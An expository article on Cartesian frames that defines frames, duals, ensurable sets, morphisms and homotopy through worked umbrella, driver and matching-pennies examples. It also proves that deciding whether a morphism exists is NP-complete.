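# Morphisms, biextensional equivalence and collapse of Cartesian frames

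## Frames as tables of possible worlds

A Cartesian frame describes an agent and its environment mathematically as a table. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the possible states of the environment, and each entry is the possible world that results from that row's option and that column's state. The same situation can have many such tables, because it can be divided into agent and environment in many ways. Much of the theory involves comparing these tables, which first requires deciding when two of them represent the same division.

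Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the idea in a sequence of posts in October and November 2020, beginning with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. He objected that the usual models of agency take as given an agent and an environment joined by a fixed channel of inputs and outputs, and rely on a single way of dividing the world into variables. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant 2020), the slides of a talk from that October, lists the idea's "conceptual parents" as Marcus Hutter's model of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment over time, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory, which supplied the table. A year later, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*. Frames are a tool for studying acts themselves, whereas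 decision theory, as they point out, starts from a set of acts and evaluates them.

### The definition, on a two-by-two example

Fix a set W and call its elements possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A and E are sets and · is a function that takes each a in A and each e in E to a world a·e in W. The elements of A are the options, and the elements of E are the environment states. (Garrabrant's own terms are "possible agents" and "possible environments". He avoids "action", since he thinks of an element of A as a way the agent can choose to be.)

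There are very few restrictions on these ingredients. A and E may be infinite or empty, and W may contain worlds that appear nowhere in the table. The entries can also be something simpler than worlds, and Garrabrant and colleagues sometimes use numbers that measure how much the agent likes an outcome.

The definition assigns exactly one world to each pair of an agent's option and an environment state, so if a coin toss affects the outcome, its result must be part of the environment state. The definition also assumes that the agent is free to choose any row. It requires no utilities or probabilities, and even when the entries are utilities, the frame does not specify which row the agent will pick.

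In Garrabrant's running example, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny. The agent's options are u (umbrella) and n (no umbrella), and the environment's states are r (rain) and s (sun). Each of the four possible worlds, ur, us, nr and ns, combines one option with one state.

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

We will call this the umbrella frame. Row u is a function from environment states to worlds that sends r to ur and s to us. Row n is another such function, which sends r to nr and s to ns. When the agent chooses an option, it chooses one of these functions, and the environment supplies the argument.

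Each column is likewise a function from options to worlds. Column r sends u to ur and n to nr. Garrabrant writes in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* that one can think of the environment as the agent's uncertainty about "what the world is as a function of my behavior".

One can present a frame as a list of functions from E to W, one for each option, or as a list of functions from A to W, one for each environment state. We use lists rather than sets because two different options may have the same function. This cannot happen in the umbrella frame, where all four entries differ. But there are only 4 × 4 = 16 functions from {r, s} to the four worlds, so any frame with these states and worlds and 17 options has at least two identical rows.

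Rows can also stand for conditional policies. Suppose the agent looks out of the window before leaving. Garrabrant then adds two rows to the table, one for carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains and one for carrying it exactly when the sun shines:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |
| **umbrella exactly if rain** | ur | ns |
| **umbrella exactly if sun** | nr | us |

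Garrabrant gives the table's four rows equal standing, rather than treating u and n as basic options and the other two as compounds built from them. One could just as well start from "match the rain" and "match the sun" and treat "always carry an umbrella" as the compound.

A Cartesian frame can also represent worlds in which the agent is absent. In a further variant, Garrabrant adds a third environment state, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. All four rows of the new column contain the same meteor world, because what the agent would have chosen makes no difference there.

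### Image, dual and ensurable sets

The image of a frame is the set of worlds that occur somewhere in its table. For the umbrella frame, it is all of W. Deleting row n shrinks the image to {ur, us} but leaves W unchanged. The image is smaller than W whenever the agent and environment together cannot bring about every conceivable world.

The dual of C = (A, E, ·) is the frame C* = (E, A, ⋆) with e⋆a = a·e. In terms of tables, one turns rows into columns and columns into rows:

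| | u | n |
|---|---|---|
| **r** | ur | nr |
| **s** | us | ns |

In the dual frame, the weather has the options and the umbrella-carrier is the environment. The definition of a frame allows this because it treats A and E symmetrically. Taking the dual twice gives back the original frame, so every notion that applies to rows has a counterpart that applies to columns.

A set S of worlds is ensurable when some option yields a world in S whatever the environment state, which means that some row of the table lies entirely inside S. Each set of worlds represents a proposition. For example, {ur, us} is the proposition that the agent has an umbrella, and row u ensures it. Row n ensures {nr, ns}. Any larger set that contains one of these rows is also ensurable, which adds the four sets of three worlds and W itself, for a total of seven of the sixteen subsets of W.

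The nine sets that the agent cannot ensure include {ur, nr}, the proposition that it rains, since each row contains a sunny world. They also include {ur, ns}, the proposition that the agent carries an umbrella exactly if it rains, since row u contains us and row n contains nr. The agent who looks out of the window can ensure {ur, ns} with the third row of the larger table and {nr, us} with the fourth, and has nine ensurable sets in total.

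Applying the same definition to the dual gives the sets that the weather can ensure. There are again seven: {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, the four sets of three worlds, and W. The agent can also ensure five of these, including {ur, us, nr}, the proposition "umbrella or rain". Taking an umbrella ensures it, and so does rain. But the two sides can never ensure contradictory propositions. If row a lies inside S and column e lies inside T, then the world a·e, where they cross, is in both sets, so S and T cannot be disjoint.

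Mathematicians knew these tables long before 2020 as Chu spaces, named after Po-Hsiang Chu, who worked out the construction as a student of the category theorist Michael Barr. nLab's *Chu spaces, simple examples* describes the simplest of them as rectangular arrays with entries from a fixed set. *Chu Spaces* (Pratt, 1999) shows how to write partially ordered sets, topological spaces and vector spaces in this form. The reading in terms of players also has precedents. Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher proposed calling such objects games in 1991, as de Paiva and Pratt recount in *Preface* (2006). In 1995 Pratt offered the table as an answer to Descartes' problem of how mind and body interact, with body along one side, mind along the other and the entries as the mechanism between them. Garrabrant states that Cartesian frames are exactly Chu spaces. He gave them a new name because the interpretation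 in terms of agency is his own and directs attention to different mathematical questions.

### Many frames for one situation

Garrabrant and colleagues use a corporation to explain why one would want more than one frame. At different levels of description, the agent can be the whole corporation, a department such as sales or finance, or a person such as the janitor or the chief executive. What the chief executive does is part of the environment when the janitor is the agent, but part of the agent when the corporation is.

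The umbrella example shows the same thing in miniature. Keep the four worlds fixed and move the line between agent and environment. A powerless bystander has one option and faces four environment states, one for each world. If instead one counts the umbrella-carrier and the weather together as a single agent, that agent has four options, one for each world, and the environment has only one state. The frames differ sharply in what their agents can ensure:

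| Who counts as the agent | Options | Environment states | Ensurable sets, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bystander | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| the umbrella-carrier | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| the weather | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| umbrella-carrier and weather together | 4 | 1 | 15 |

The bystander's single row contains all four worlds, so the bystander can ensure only W. In the last frame each row consists of a single world, so the agent can ensure any nonempty set. Yet all four frames have the same image and describe the same day.

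Garrabrant treats the division into agent and environment as a way of thinking about the world, so he does not ask which frame is correct. He uses the word "frame" to reflect this. "Cartesian" refers to the clean separation between agent and environment within each frame, like that between the soul and its environment in Descartes. One can accept this separation as a useful simplification without believing that it exists in the world.

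This attitude makes it harder to tell whether two tables agree. There is no true table to check them against, so the standard of agreement has to come from comparing the tables with one another.

### When do two tables count as the same split?

The four frames above divide the day differently, and a good standard should treat them as distinct. Other pairs of tables seem to differ only in bookkeeping, and the standard should also specify how much of that difference to ignore.

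By the strictest standard, two frames are the same split only if they are identical as triples. The order of the rows does not matter, since A is a set. But replacing u and n with 1 and 0 gives a different triple, even though every world stays in the same place in the table.

A more lenient standard therefore overlooks labels. It counts two tables as the same when one can rename the options and the environment states of the first, one for one, so as to get the second (mathematicians call such a renaming an isomorphism). This takes care of 1 and 0. It does not take care of the following table, in which the agent can carry the umbrella in either hand:

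| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u, left hand** | ur | us |
| **u, right hand** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

Renaming can't turn three rows into two, but the ensurable sets are the same seven as before because repeating a row doesn't change them. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that two acts with exactly the same outcomes are one act as far as the agent is concerned. That suggests a standard in which we delete repeated rows and repeated columns before comparing frames. Someone might object that left and right are different hands, and that the rows look alike only because these four worlds don't specify which hand is used. Even then, the problem could be either the standard or the choice of worlds.

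A quite different approach compares tables through the maps between them, without mentioning repeated rows. It borrows the notions of category, composition and identity from category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows from one object to another. Sets with functions between them are the standard example. When one arrow ends where another begins, composition combines the two into a single arrow. For functions f from X to Y and g from Y to Z, the composite g∘f applies f first, sending x to g(f(x)). Grouping does not matter, so (k∘g)∘f and k∘(g∘f) are the same arrow. Every object also has an identity, an arrow from the object to itself that leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. For a set, the identity is the function that sends each element to itself.

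Frames over a fixed W form a category, which Garrabrant writes as Chu(W). A morphism from one frame to another is a pair of functions that agree on the resulting worlds. One function maps the first frame's options to the second's, and the other maps the second frame's environment states to the first's. One could count two frames as the same split if each can be mapped into the other.

Sets show why that proposal needs caution. Functions exist in both directions between {u, n} and {r, s, m}, although the sets differ in size. A round trip from the larger set through the smaller one can reach at most two elements, so it can never be the identity. Two sets have the same size if there is a pair of maps between them whose round trips are both the identity. For frames, one has to decide how close to the identity a round trip must come, if at all, before two tables count as the same split.

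## Morphisms, shown on a driver who gains a new road

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate maps between frames with a driver who can take either a seaside road or the highway. On a sunny day the seaside road gets her there on time with a good view, an outcome she rates 7. Clouds hide the view, which lowers the rating to 5, and rain also makes her late, which lowers it to 1. The highway is fast in any weather, and she always rates it 5. Her frame, with the ratings as entries, is C:

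| C | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a country road that is as fast as the highway, has a nice view and does not depend on the weather. She rates it 6. Her new frame is D:

| D | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **country** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Morphisms relate only frames over the same set of worlds, so we take W = {1, 5, 6, 7} for both, although 6 never occurs in C. We write A and E for the options and states of C, and B and F for those of D. It helps to treat "rainy in C" and "rainy in D" as separate objects, even though they share a label, because we will define functions between E and F.

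### The definition, and why one function runs backward

A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g runs forward, from C's options to D's. The function h runs backward, from D's states to C's.

An option a of C and a state f of D have no entry in either table, since C has no column f and D has no row a. But g maps a to a row of D and h maps f to a column of C, so we can look up g(a)⋆f in D and a·h(f) in C. The equation requires these two entries to be the same world.

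If both functions instead ran forward, with h from E to F and the condition g(a)⋆h(e) = a·e, D's table would contain a copy of C's, but the states of D that h misses would be unconstrained. For example, the sunny column of C, with entries 7 and 5, is a table contained in C's, yet its driver can guarantee a 7 and C's driver cannot. Running h backward avoids this problem because every state of D then needs a counterpart in C.

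The same pattern occurs in topology. *Chu representations of categories related to constructive mathematics* (2021) writes a topological space as a table of points against open sets, with a 1 wherever the point lies in the set. A continuous function k from X to Y carries points forward and open sets backward, taking each open set U of Y to its preimage, the set of points in X that k sends into U. The morphism equation then means that k(x) lies in U exactly when x lies in the preimage of U.

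Composition also has to respect the two directions. Let (g₀, h₀) be a morphism from C₀ to C₁ and (g₁, h₁) a morphism from C₁ to C₂, and write ·₀, ·₁ and ·₂ for the three tables. The composite is the pair (g₁∘g₀, h₀∘h₁). The order is reversed in the second function because a state of C₂ has to pass through C₁ on its way back to C₀. For any option a of C₀ and any state f of C₂,

g₁(g₀(a)) ·₂ f = g₀(a) ·₁ h₁(f) = a ·₀ h₀(h₁(f)).

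The first step applies the morphism equation for (g₁, h₁) to the option g₀(a) and the state f. The second applies the equation for (g₀, h₀) to a and h₁(f). The composite is therefore a morphism. Composition of morphisms is associative because composition of functions is, and the identity functions on A and E form the identity morphism of C, so the frames over W form a category.

An isomorphism is a morphism (g, h) in which both functions are bijections, meaning that each pairs off the elements of its two sets one for one. We write C ≅ D when an isomorphism from C to D exists. Its inverse (g⁻¹, h⁻¹) is a morphism from D to C. For any b in B and e in E, substituting a = g⁻¹(b) and f = h⁻¹(e) into the morphism equation gives b⋆h⁻¹(e) = g⁻¹(b)·e, which is the equation the inverse must satisfy. In the driver example, C and D are not isomorphic, because two roads cannot be paired off one for one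 with three.

Finally, dualising reverses the direction of every morphism. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, then (h, g) is a morphism from D* to C*, as Garrabrant points out in his slides. The equation stays the same, but the rows and columns of both tables are swapped.

### Every morphism between the two frames

With tables this small, we can find all the morphisms by hand.

Let (g, h) be a morphism from C to D. The highway row of C contains only 5s, so whatever h is, the row g(highway) must contain only 5s too. Highway is the only such row in D, so g sends highway to highway. The seaside row of C contains no 6, so g cannot send seaside to the country road, which leaves two possibilities.

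If g sends seaside to seaside, then the seaside entries of C at h(rainy), h(cloudy) and h(sunny) must be 1, 5 and 7. Each of these numbers occurs only once in that row, so h must send each kind of weather to the weather of the same name. This morphism is the inclusion of C in D, which Garrabrant and colleagues give as their example.

If g sends seaside to highway, then the seaside entry of C must be 5 at h(f) for every f. That entry is 5 only in the cloudy column, so h sends all three kinds of weather to cloudy. Now g sends both options to highway, and the equation holds in all six cases because both sides are always 5.

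There are thus exactly two morphisms from C to D and none from D to C. A morphism from D to C would have to send the country road to a row of C in which every entry is 6, but the world 6 never occurs in C.

The same reasoning gives the morphisms from each frame to itself:

| From | To | Morphisms | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | D | 2 | the inclusion; both roads to highway and all weather to cloudy |
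| D | C | 0 | |
| C | C | 2 | the identity; both roads to highway and all weather to cloudy |
| D | D | 2 | the identity; seaside to highway, the other two roads fixed, and all weather to cloudy |

The second morphism from C to D is the composition of the inclusion of C in D followed by the second map from D to itself. Seaside goes to seaside and then to highway, and each state of D goes back to cloudy in D and then to cloudy in C.

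That second morphism is a case of a general construction. Suppose C has a column with the same world w in every entry, and D has a row with w in every entry. Sending all of C's options to that row and all of D's states to that column then gives a morphism, because both sides of every equation equal w. Here w is 5, the column is cloudy and the row is highway. Such a morphism exists however different the rest of the two tables are, so we learn very little about them from it.

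In each case above, the choice of g left only one possible h because C has no repeated columns. If (g, h) and (g, h′) are both morphisms from C to D, then a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f = a·h′(f) for every a, so h(f) and h′(f) label identical columns of C. If C has no repeated columns, then h = h′. Similarly, h determines g when D has no repeated rows. *Bifinite Chu Spaces* (2009) states the combined result that each function determines the other when neither table has repeated rows or columns. When a table does have repeats, different morphisms can produce exactly the same worlds.

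### A morphism as an interface

Garrabrant interprets morphisms in two ways. In the first, a morphism from C to D is an interface that lets C's agent play against D's environment. The agent picks an option a from A, the environment supplies a state f from F, and the resulting world is a⋄f = g(a)⋆f. This defines a new frame, (A, F, ⋄).

For the inclusion, this frame has the same entries as C. The driver who knows two roads faces the weather of D and gets what she would have got before. For the second morphism, the table is

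| | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the driver chooses the seaside road and it rains in D. On D's side of the interface, a car takes the highway in the rain, which gives 5. On C's side, a driver takes the seaside road under cloud, which also gives 5. The outcome never conflicts with either side's table. Garrabrant's *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020), a post in the original sequence, describes this as letting the agent play another frame's game while still thinking it is playing its own.

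The intermediate frame splits the morphism into two steps. The first, (id, h) from C to (A, F, ⋄), keeps the options and changes the states, where id is the identity function on A. The second, (g, id) from (A, F, ⋄) to D, keeps the states and changes the options, where id is the identity function on F. Both satisfy the morphism equation by the definition of ⋄, and their composite is (g, h).

This lets us look for morphisms without writing down any functions. We draw an empty grid with a row for each option of C and a column for each state of D, and try to fill it so that every row is a copy of some row of D and every column is a copy of some column of C. Each way of choosing the copies is a morphism. In the driver's case, the grid has two rows of three cells, and the only ways to fill it are with C's own table and the table of 5s above.

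Garrabrant remarks that large frames chosen at random typically have no morphisms between them. This is because a morphism's two functions involve only one choice for each row and one for each column of the grid, but they must satisfy an equation for every cell, and the number of cells grows much faster than the number of rows and columns.

### A morphism as a comparison of strength

In Garrabrant's second reading, a morphism from C to D shows that D's agent is at least as strong as C's, because D's agent can copy C's. Where C's agent would choose a, D's agent chooses g(a). Whatever state f then occurs, the resulting world is the one a would produce in C in state h(f). Garrabrant calls this strategy-stealing.

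It follows that D's agent can ensure every set of worlds that C's agent can. Suppose C's agent can ensure a set S. Then it has an option a with a·e in S for every e in E. For every f in F, g(a)⋆f = a·h(f), which is in S because h(f) is in E. The option g(a) therefore ensures S in D.

A second proof uses the fact that morphisms compose. For a set S, consider a bystander who has one option and faces one state for each world in S, with that world as the entry. A morphism from this frame to C picks an option a of C and matches each state e of C with the world a·e, which has to lie in S. So a morphism exists exactly when some row of C lies inside S, that is, when S is ensurable in C. If S is ensurable in C, composing this morphism with one from C to D gives a morphism from the bystander's frame to D, so S is ensurable in D too.

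C's driver can ensure {5} by taking the highway, and hence every set that contains 5. The seaside road adds no further sets, because its row also contains a 5. C's driver can therefore ensure eight of the sixteen subsets of W. D's driver can ensure these and also every set that contains 6, for a total of twelve.

Dualising reverses the direction of a morphism, so the inclusion gives a morphism from D* to C*, and the weather in C is at least as strong as the weather in D. The cloudy column of C contains only 5s, so clouds ensure {5} when the driver has two roads, but the smallest set they ensure when the driver has three is {5, 6}.

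Copying requires more than having the same ensurable sets. Take the umbrella frame, and compare it with one in which the weather depends on what the agent does:

| | rain only on umbrella-carriers | rain only on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | ns | nr |

Row u still contains ur and us, and row n still contains nr and ns, so the seven ensurable sets are the same as before. But there is no morphism from the umbrella frame to this one. It would have to send u to u, since only that row contains worlds with an umbrella, and n to n. Because the first column of this frame contains ur and ns, the umbrella frame would then need a column with both, and it has none. The same argument rules out a morphism in the other direction. Ensurable sets depend on which worlds each row contains, while a morphism also depends on how the worlds in different rows line up.

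Strength in this sense does not depend on preference. By her own ratings, a driver who knows only the country road is always better off than one who knows only the highway, yet there is no morphism in either direction, because one table contains only 6s and the other only 5s. The morphism equation requires both sides to be the same world, so a better world does not satisfy it. Other notions of map are looser. For tables whose entries are only yes or no, *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* (2024) discusses two related kinds, from Valeria de Paiva's Dialectica-like category and from Peter Vojtáš's generalized Galois–Tukey connections. A pair of functions is a morphism in the present sense exactly when it is a map of both kinds.

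### Deleting the rain

The idea of comparing an agent with a slightly altered version of herself comes from Garrabrant's post, which uses the example of a student deciding whether to stay up studying for a test. If she ignores the test, she always gets a C+. If she studies, her grade depends on whether she oversleeps and, if not, on whether her teacher is typical or unusually demanding. Yesterday she could also have planned to copy another student's answers for a sure A+, but she has since decided not to cheat. Yesterday's frame is today's with an extra row, and there is a morphism from today's to yesterday's, just as there is from C to D.

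Garrabrant also considers the case where the student learns that her teacher is demanding. This deletes the column for the typical teacher, and there is again a morphism from the original frame to the altered one. In general, deleting a column of C gives a morphism from C to the smaller frame. This morphism maps each option and each remaining state to itself. The agent counts as stronger because she has fewer states to deal with.

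We can test this reading on the driver by deleting the rainy column from C:

| C without rain | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 |

There are two morphisms from C to this frame. One fixes both roads and sends cloudy to cloudy and sunny to sunny. The other sends both roads to the highway and both states to cloudy. So, as expected, the driver who is safe from rain is at least as strong as the driver in C.

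But there is also a morphism back. In the frame without rain, both roads yield 5 under cloud, and in C the highway yields 5 in any weather. So we can send both roads to the highway and all three states of C to cloudy. This is the only morphism in this direction. If g sent seaside to seaside, the frame without rain would need an outcome of 1 to match seaside in the rainy state of C, and it has none.

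If we judge only by whether morphisms exist, each driver is at least as strong as the other. That is hard to accept, because without rain the driver has a road that never scores below 5 and may score 7, and C's driver has no such road. This difference does not affect which sets are ensurable, since the highway alone makes every set containing 5 ensurable in both frames. The morphism back to C drops the seaside road and copies only the highway.

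The cloudy column makes this possible. Without it, C has rows (1 7) and (5 5), and the frame without rain has a single sunny column with entries 7 and 5. A morphism from the frame without rain to C would have to send seaside to a row with 7 in both states. C has no such row, so only the morphism in the expected direction remains. Similarly, in the student's case, Garrabrant finds no morphism in either direction between the frame with the extra option and the one with the known teacher.

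Garrabrant acknowledges that "stronger" conflates having more options with having an environment that can interfere less. The inclusion of C in D shows the first, and deleting the rainy column shows the second. Checking only whether a morphism exists captures neither notion, since frames that are not equivalent can have morphisms in both directions. One has to look at what the morphisms do, and in particular at what remains after mapping from one frame to the other and back.

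### How hard it is to find a morphism

We could list every morphism for the driver, but Garrabrant knew of no efficient method that works for all frames. He conjectured that deciding whether there is a morphism from one finite frame to another might be NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which we can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size of the question. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, in that a fast method for any one would give a fast method for every question in NP. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

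Checking a proposed morphism is quick, but the number of candidates grows rapidly with the size of the frames. To check a candidate from C to D, one compares two entries for each option a of C and each state f of D, which takes 2 × 3 = 6 comparisons. There are 3² = 9 functions g and 3³ = 27 functions h, which makes 243 candidate pairs. For two frames with 20 options and 20 states each, checking one candidate takes 400 comparisons, but there are 20⁴⁰ candidates, or about 10⁵².

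No proof of the conjecture for Cartesian frames seems to have appeared under that name, but one follows from work on crosswords. Filling the grid described above amounts to solving a crossword without clues, in which the across words must be rows of D and the down words must be columns of C. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games and puzzles, credits Harry Lewis and Christos Papadimitriou with a proof that filling a grid from a given word list is NP-complete, even when the grid has no blocked squares. Garey and Johnson reported that result in their 1979 textbook. A morphism may use the same row or column more than once, though, so we need the version of the puzzle that allows repeated words. Gourvès, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) treat this version separately in *Filling Crosswords is Very Hard*, and we can adapt their construction to frames.

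They start from a problem long known to be NP-complete, called Independent Set. In everyday terms, a host knows which pairs of guests have quarrelled and wants to seat k guests with no quarrel among them. Leave out any guest who has quarrelled with nobody, since such a guest can always have a seat. Now make a frame Q with a row for each remaining guest and a column for each quarrel, and enter 1 if the guest took part in the quarrel and 0 otherwise. If Ann has quarrelled with Bob, and Bob with Cleo, then Q is

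| Q | Ann–Bob | Bob–Cleo |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1 | 0 |
| **Bob** | 1 | 1 |
| **Cleo** | 0 | 1 |

Make a second frame P with a row for each of the k seats. Its columns are the column of 0s and the k columns that contain a single 1. For two seats, this gives

| P | neither | first | second |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seat 1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **seat 2** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A morphism from P to Q assigns a guest to each seat, and the columns of P ensure that no quarrel involves more than one seat. Ann and Cleo give the rows (1 0) and (0 1). Both columns of the matrix these rows form occur in P, so there is a morphism. If we seat Ann with Bob, the first column becomes two 1s, which P does not contain.

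The general proof works the same way. If k guests have no quarrel among them, then each quarrel involves at most one of them, so every column of the grid has at most one 1 and occurs in P. Conversely, suppose there is a morphism from P to Q. It cannot seat two guests who have quarrelled with each other, because the column for their quarrel would contain two 1s. It also cannot put the same guest in two seats, because every guest in Q has quarrelled with somebody and the column for that quarrel would contain two 1s. So the morphism gives k different guests, no two of whom have quarrelled with each other.

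P and Q are quick to write down from the list of quarrels, so a fast way to tell whether a morphism exists would also solve the seating problem fast, and with it every other problem in NP. Since a proposed morphism is also quick to check, Garrabrant's conjecture is correct, even for frames over only two worlds.

The difficulty comes from the number of options in the first frame. Once we fix g, finding h is easy. For each state f of the second frame, we read off the column of worlds g(a)⋆f and look for the same column in the first frame. From C to D, we need to try only nine functions g instead of 243 pairs. In general, the number of functions to try is the number of D's options raised to the power of the number of C's options. Gourvès and colleagues prove that no method does much better in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long any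 method must take to solve a certain basic problem in logic. Under this hypothesis, the exponent in the worst-case running time of any method for the crossword must grow at least as fast as the number of across words, and in the construction with P and Q each across word is an option of the first frame.

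## Homotopic morphisms, shown on two two-by-two frames

To compare two frames by mapping one into the other and back, we need a standard for how close the round trip comes to the identity. Garrabrant's standard uses a relation called homotopy. Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) from C to D are homotopic if (g₀, h₁), which combines the forward function of the first with the backward function of the second, is also a morphism. This pair often fails to be a morphism, because h₁ must satisfy the morphism condition with g₁ but need not satisfy it with g₀.

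### Matching pennies

Garrabrant illustrates such a failure with a frame over two worlds, w₀ and w₁. We can read it as a game of matching pennies. The agent and the environment each lay down a coin. In w₁ the coins show the same side, and in w₀ they show different sides. We will call this the matching frame, M:

| M | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | w₁ | w₀ |
| **tails** | w₀ | w₁ |

We will find every self-map of M, meaning every morphism from M to itself. There are four functions from the set of options to itself and four from the set of states to itself, so there are 16 candidate pairs (g, h).

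Suppose g sends both options to heads. The morphism equation for the state heads then requires heads·h(heads) and tails·h(heads) both to be w₁, so the column h(heads) would contain w₁ twice, but no column of M does. If g sends both options to tails, the same equation requires a column that contains w₀ twice, and M has no such column either. So g must be the identity or the swap of heads and tails.

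Since M has no repeated columns, each of these allows at most one h. If g is the identity on the options, h is the identity on the states. If g is the swap, the column h(heads) must have tails·heads = w₀ in the heads row and heads·heads = w₁ in the tails row. That is the tails column, so h sends heads to tails, and by the same reasoning it sends tails to heads. This double swap is a morphism because turning over the agent's coin changes the outcome in the same way as turning over the environment's coin.

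M therefore has two self-maps, the identity and the double swap, and they are not homotopic. The pair with the identity on options and the swap on states is not a morphism, because that would require heads·heads, which is w₁, to equal heads·tails, which is w₀. The pair with the swap on options and the identity on states fails too, because it would require tails·heads to equal heads·heads.

The double swap turns a match into a mismatch because it turns over only one coin for any given outcome. Turning over both would not change whether they match. When the agent plays a and the environment plays f, we can compute the world as g(a)·f, with only the agent's coin turned over, or as a·h(f), with only the environment's coin turned over.

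### One table for each morphism

When a morphism (g, h) from C to D serves as an interface, it defines a table with C's options as rows, D's states as columns and the worlds g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) as entries. We will call this the morphism's table. The identity on M has M itself as its table, and the double swap has the table with w₀ and w₁ exchanged:

| double swap | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **heads** | w₀ | w₁ |
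| **tails** | w₁ | w₀ |

Two morphisms are homotopic exactly when they have the same table. The mixed pair (g₀, h₁) is a morphism if and only if g₀(a)⋆f = a·h₁(f) for every a and f. The left side is the (a, f) entry in the table of (g₀, h₀), and the right side is the (a, f) entry in the table of (g₁, h₁).

It follows that being homotopic is an equivalence relation. Every morphism has the same table as itself. If one morphism has the same table as another, the converse holds as well, and two morphisms that each share a table with a third share it with each other. Garrabrant proves the same facts directly from the morphism equations. For symmetry, his argument is the chain

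g₁(a)⋆f = a·h₁(f) = g₀(a)⋆f = a·h₀(f).

The outer equalities hold because (g₁, h₁) and (g₀, h₀) are morphisms, and the middle one holds because (g₀, h₁) is. Together they imply that (g₁, h₀) is a morphism too, so it was enough to check one mixed pair for the matching frame.

The relation also survives composition. Let (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) be homotopic morphisms from C₀ to C₁, and let (j₀, k₀) and (j₁, k₁) be homotopic morphisms from C₁ to C₂. Their composites are (j₀∘g₀, h₀∘k₀) and (j₁∘g₁, h₁∘k₁), so we have to show that (j₀∘g₀, h₁∘k₁) is a morphism. For any option a of C₀ and any state x of C₂,

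j₀(g₀(a)) ·₂ x = g₀(a) ·₁ k₁(x) = a ·₀ h₁(k₁(x)).

The first equality uses the mixed pair (j₀, k₁) and the second uses (g₀, h₁), both of which are morphisms by assumption. So replacing any morphism in a composite with a homotopic one gives a composite homotopic to the original.

### What homotopic morphisms can differ in

If two morphisms have the same table, then g₀(a)⋆f = g₁(a)⋆f for every state f of D. So g₀(a) and g₁(a) are either the same option of D or duplicate options with identical rows. Similarly, h₀(f) and h₁(f) are either the same state of C or duplicate states with identical columns. Conversely, if g₀(a) and g₁(a) have the same row for every a, the tables agree. Homotopic morphisms can therefore differ only in which duplicates they map to.

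For example, the frame of the agent who can carry her umbrella in either hand is the umbrella frame with row u written twice, once for each hand. A morphism from the umbrella frame to hers must send n to n, since no other row contains worlds without an umbrella, and it must match each kind of weather with itself. But it can send u to the row for either hand. The two resulting morphisms both have the umbrella frame as their table, so they are homotopic.

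Her frame also has four self-maps, all homotopic to one another. Each fixes n and the weather, and sends each of the two umbrella rows to itself or to the other. One is the identity, one swaps the two rows, one sends both to the row for the left hand, and one sends both to the row for the right hand.

When C has no repeated columns and D has no repeated rows, homotopic morphisms from C to D are equal, because there are no duplicates to choose between. The two morphisms from the driver's old frame to the one she has after gaining a country road are therefore not homotopic. One has her old frame as its table, and the other has a table of 5s.

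### Self-maps homotopic to the identity

The table of the identity on C is C itself. A self-map (g, h) is therefore homotopic to the identity exactly when g(a)·e = a·e for every a and e, that is, when g sends each option to itself or to a duplicate. Equivalently, h sends each state to itself or to a duplicate.

In particular, a self-map of C with one identity component is always homotopic to the identity. If h is the identity on states, the morphism equation is already g(a)·e = a·e. If g is the identity on options, the equation is a·e = a·h(e). In both cases the table is the same as C's.

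The converse fails for a frame with two options and two states in which all four entries are the same world w. All 16 pairs of functions are morphisms, because both sides of every equation are w, and all 16 have the same table. So the self-map that swaps both the rows and the columns is homotopic to the identity, although neither of its functions is the identity.

Garrabrant and colleagues often use the shortcut to prove that two frames are equivalent. Where they can, they choose morphisms whose functions on one side are identities. Each composite then has an identity component, so it is homotopic to the identity whatever the other functions are, provided both pairs of functions are morphisms.

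### The morphisms as options of a frame

The morphisms from C to D are the options of a new frame, which Garrabrant writes as C⊸D and pronounces "C lollipop D". The symbol comes from linear logic. The states of C⊸D are the pairs (a, f), where a is an option of C and f is a state of D. The entry for the morphism (g, h) and the pair (a, f) is g(a)⋆f.

Each row of C⊸D is thus a morphism's table written out on a single line, and two morphisms are homotopic exactly when they are duplicate rows of C⊸D. For the matching frame, the rows are:

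| M⊸M | heads, heads | heads, tails | tails, heads | tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **identity** | w₁ | w₀ | w₀ | w₁ |
| **double swap** | w₀ | w₁ | w₁ | w₀ |

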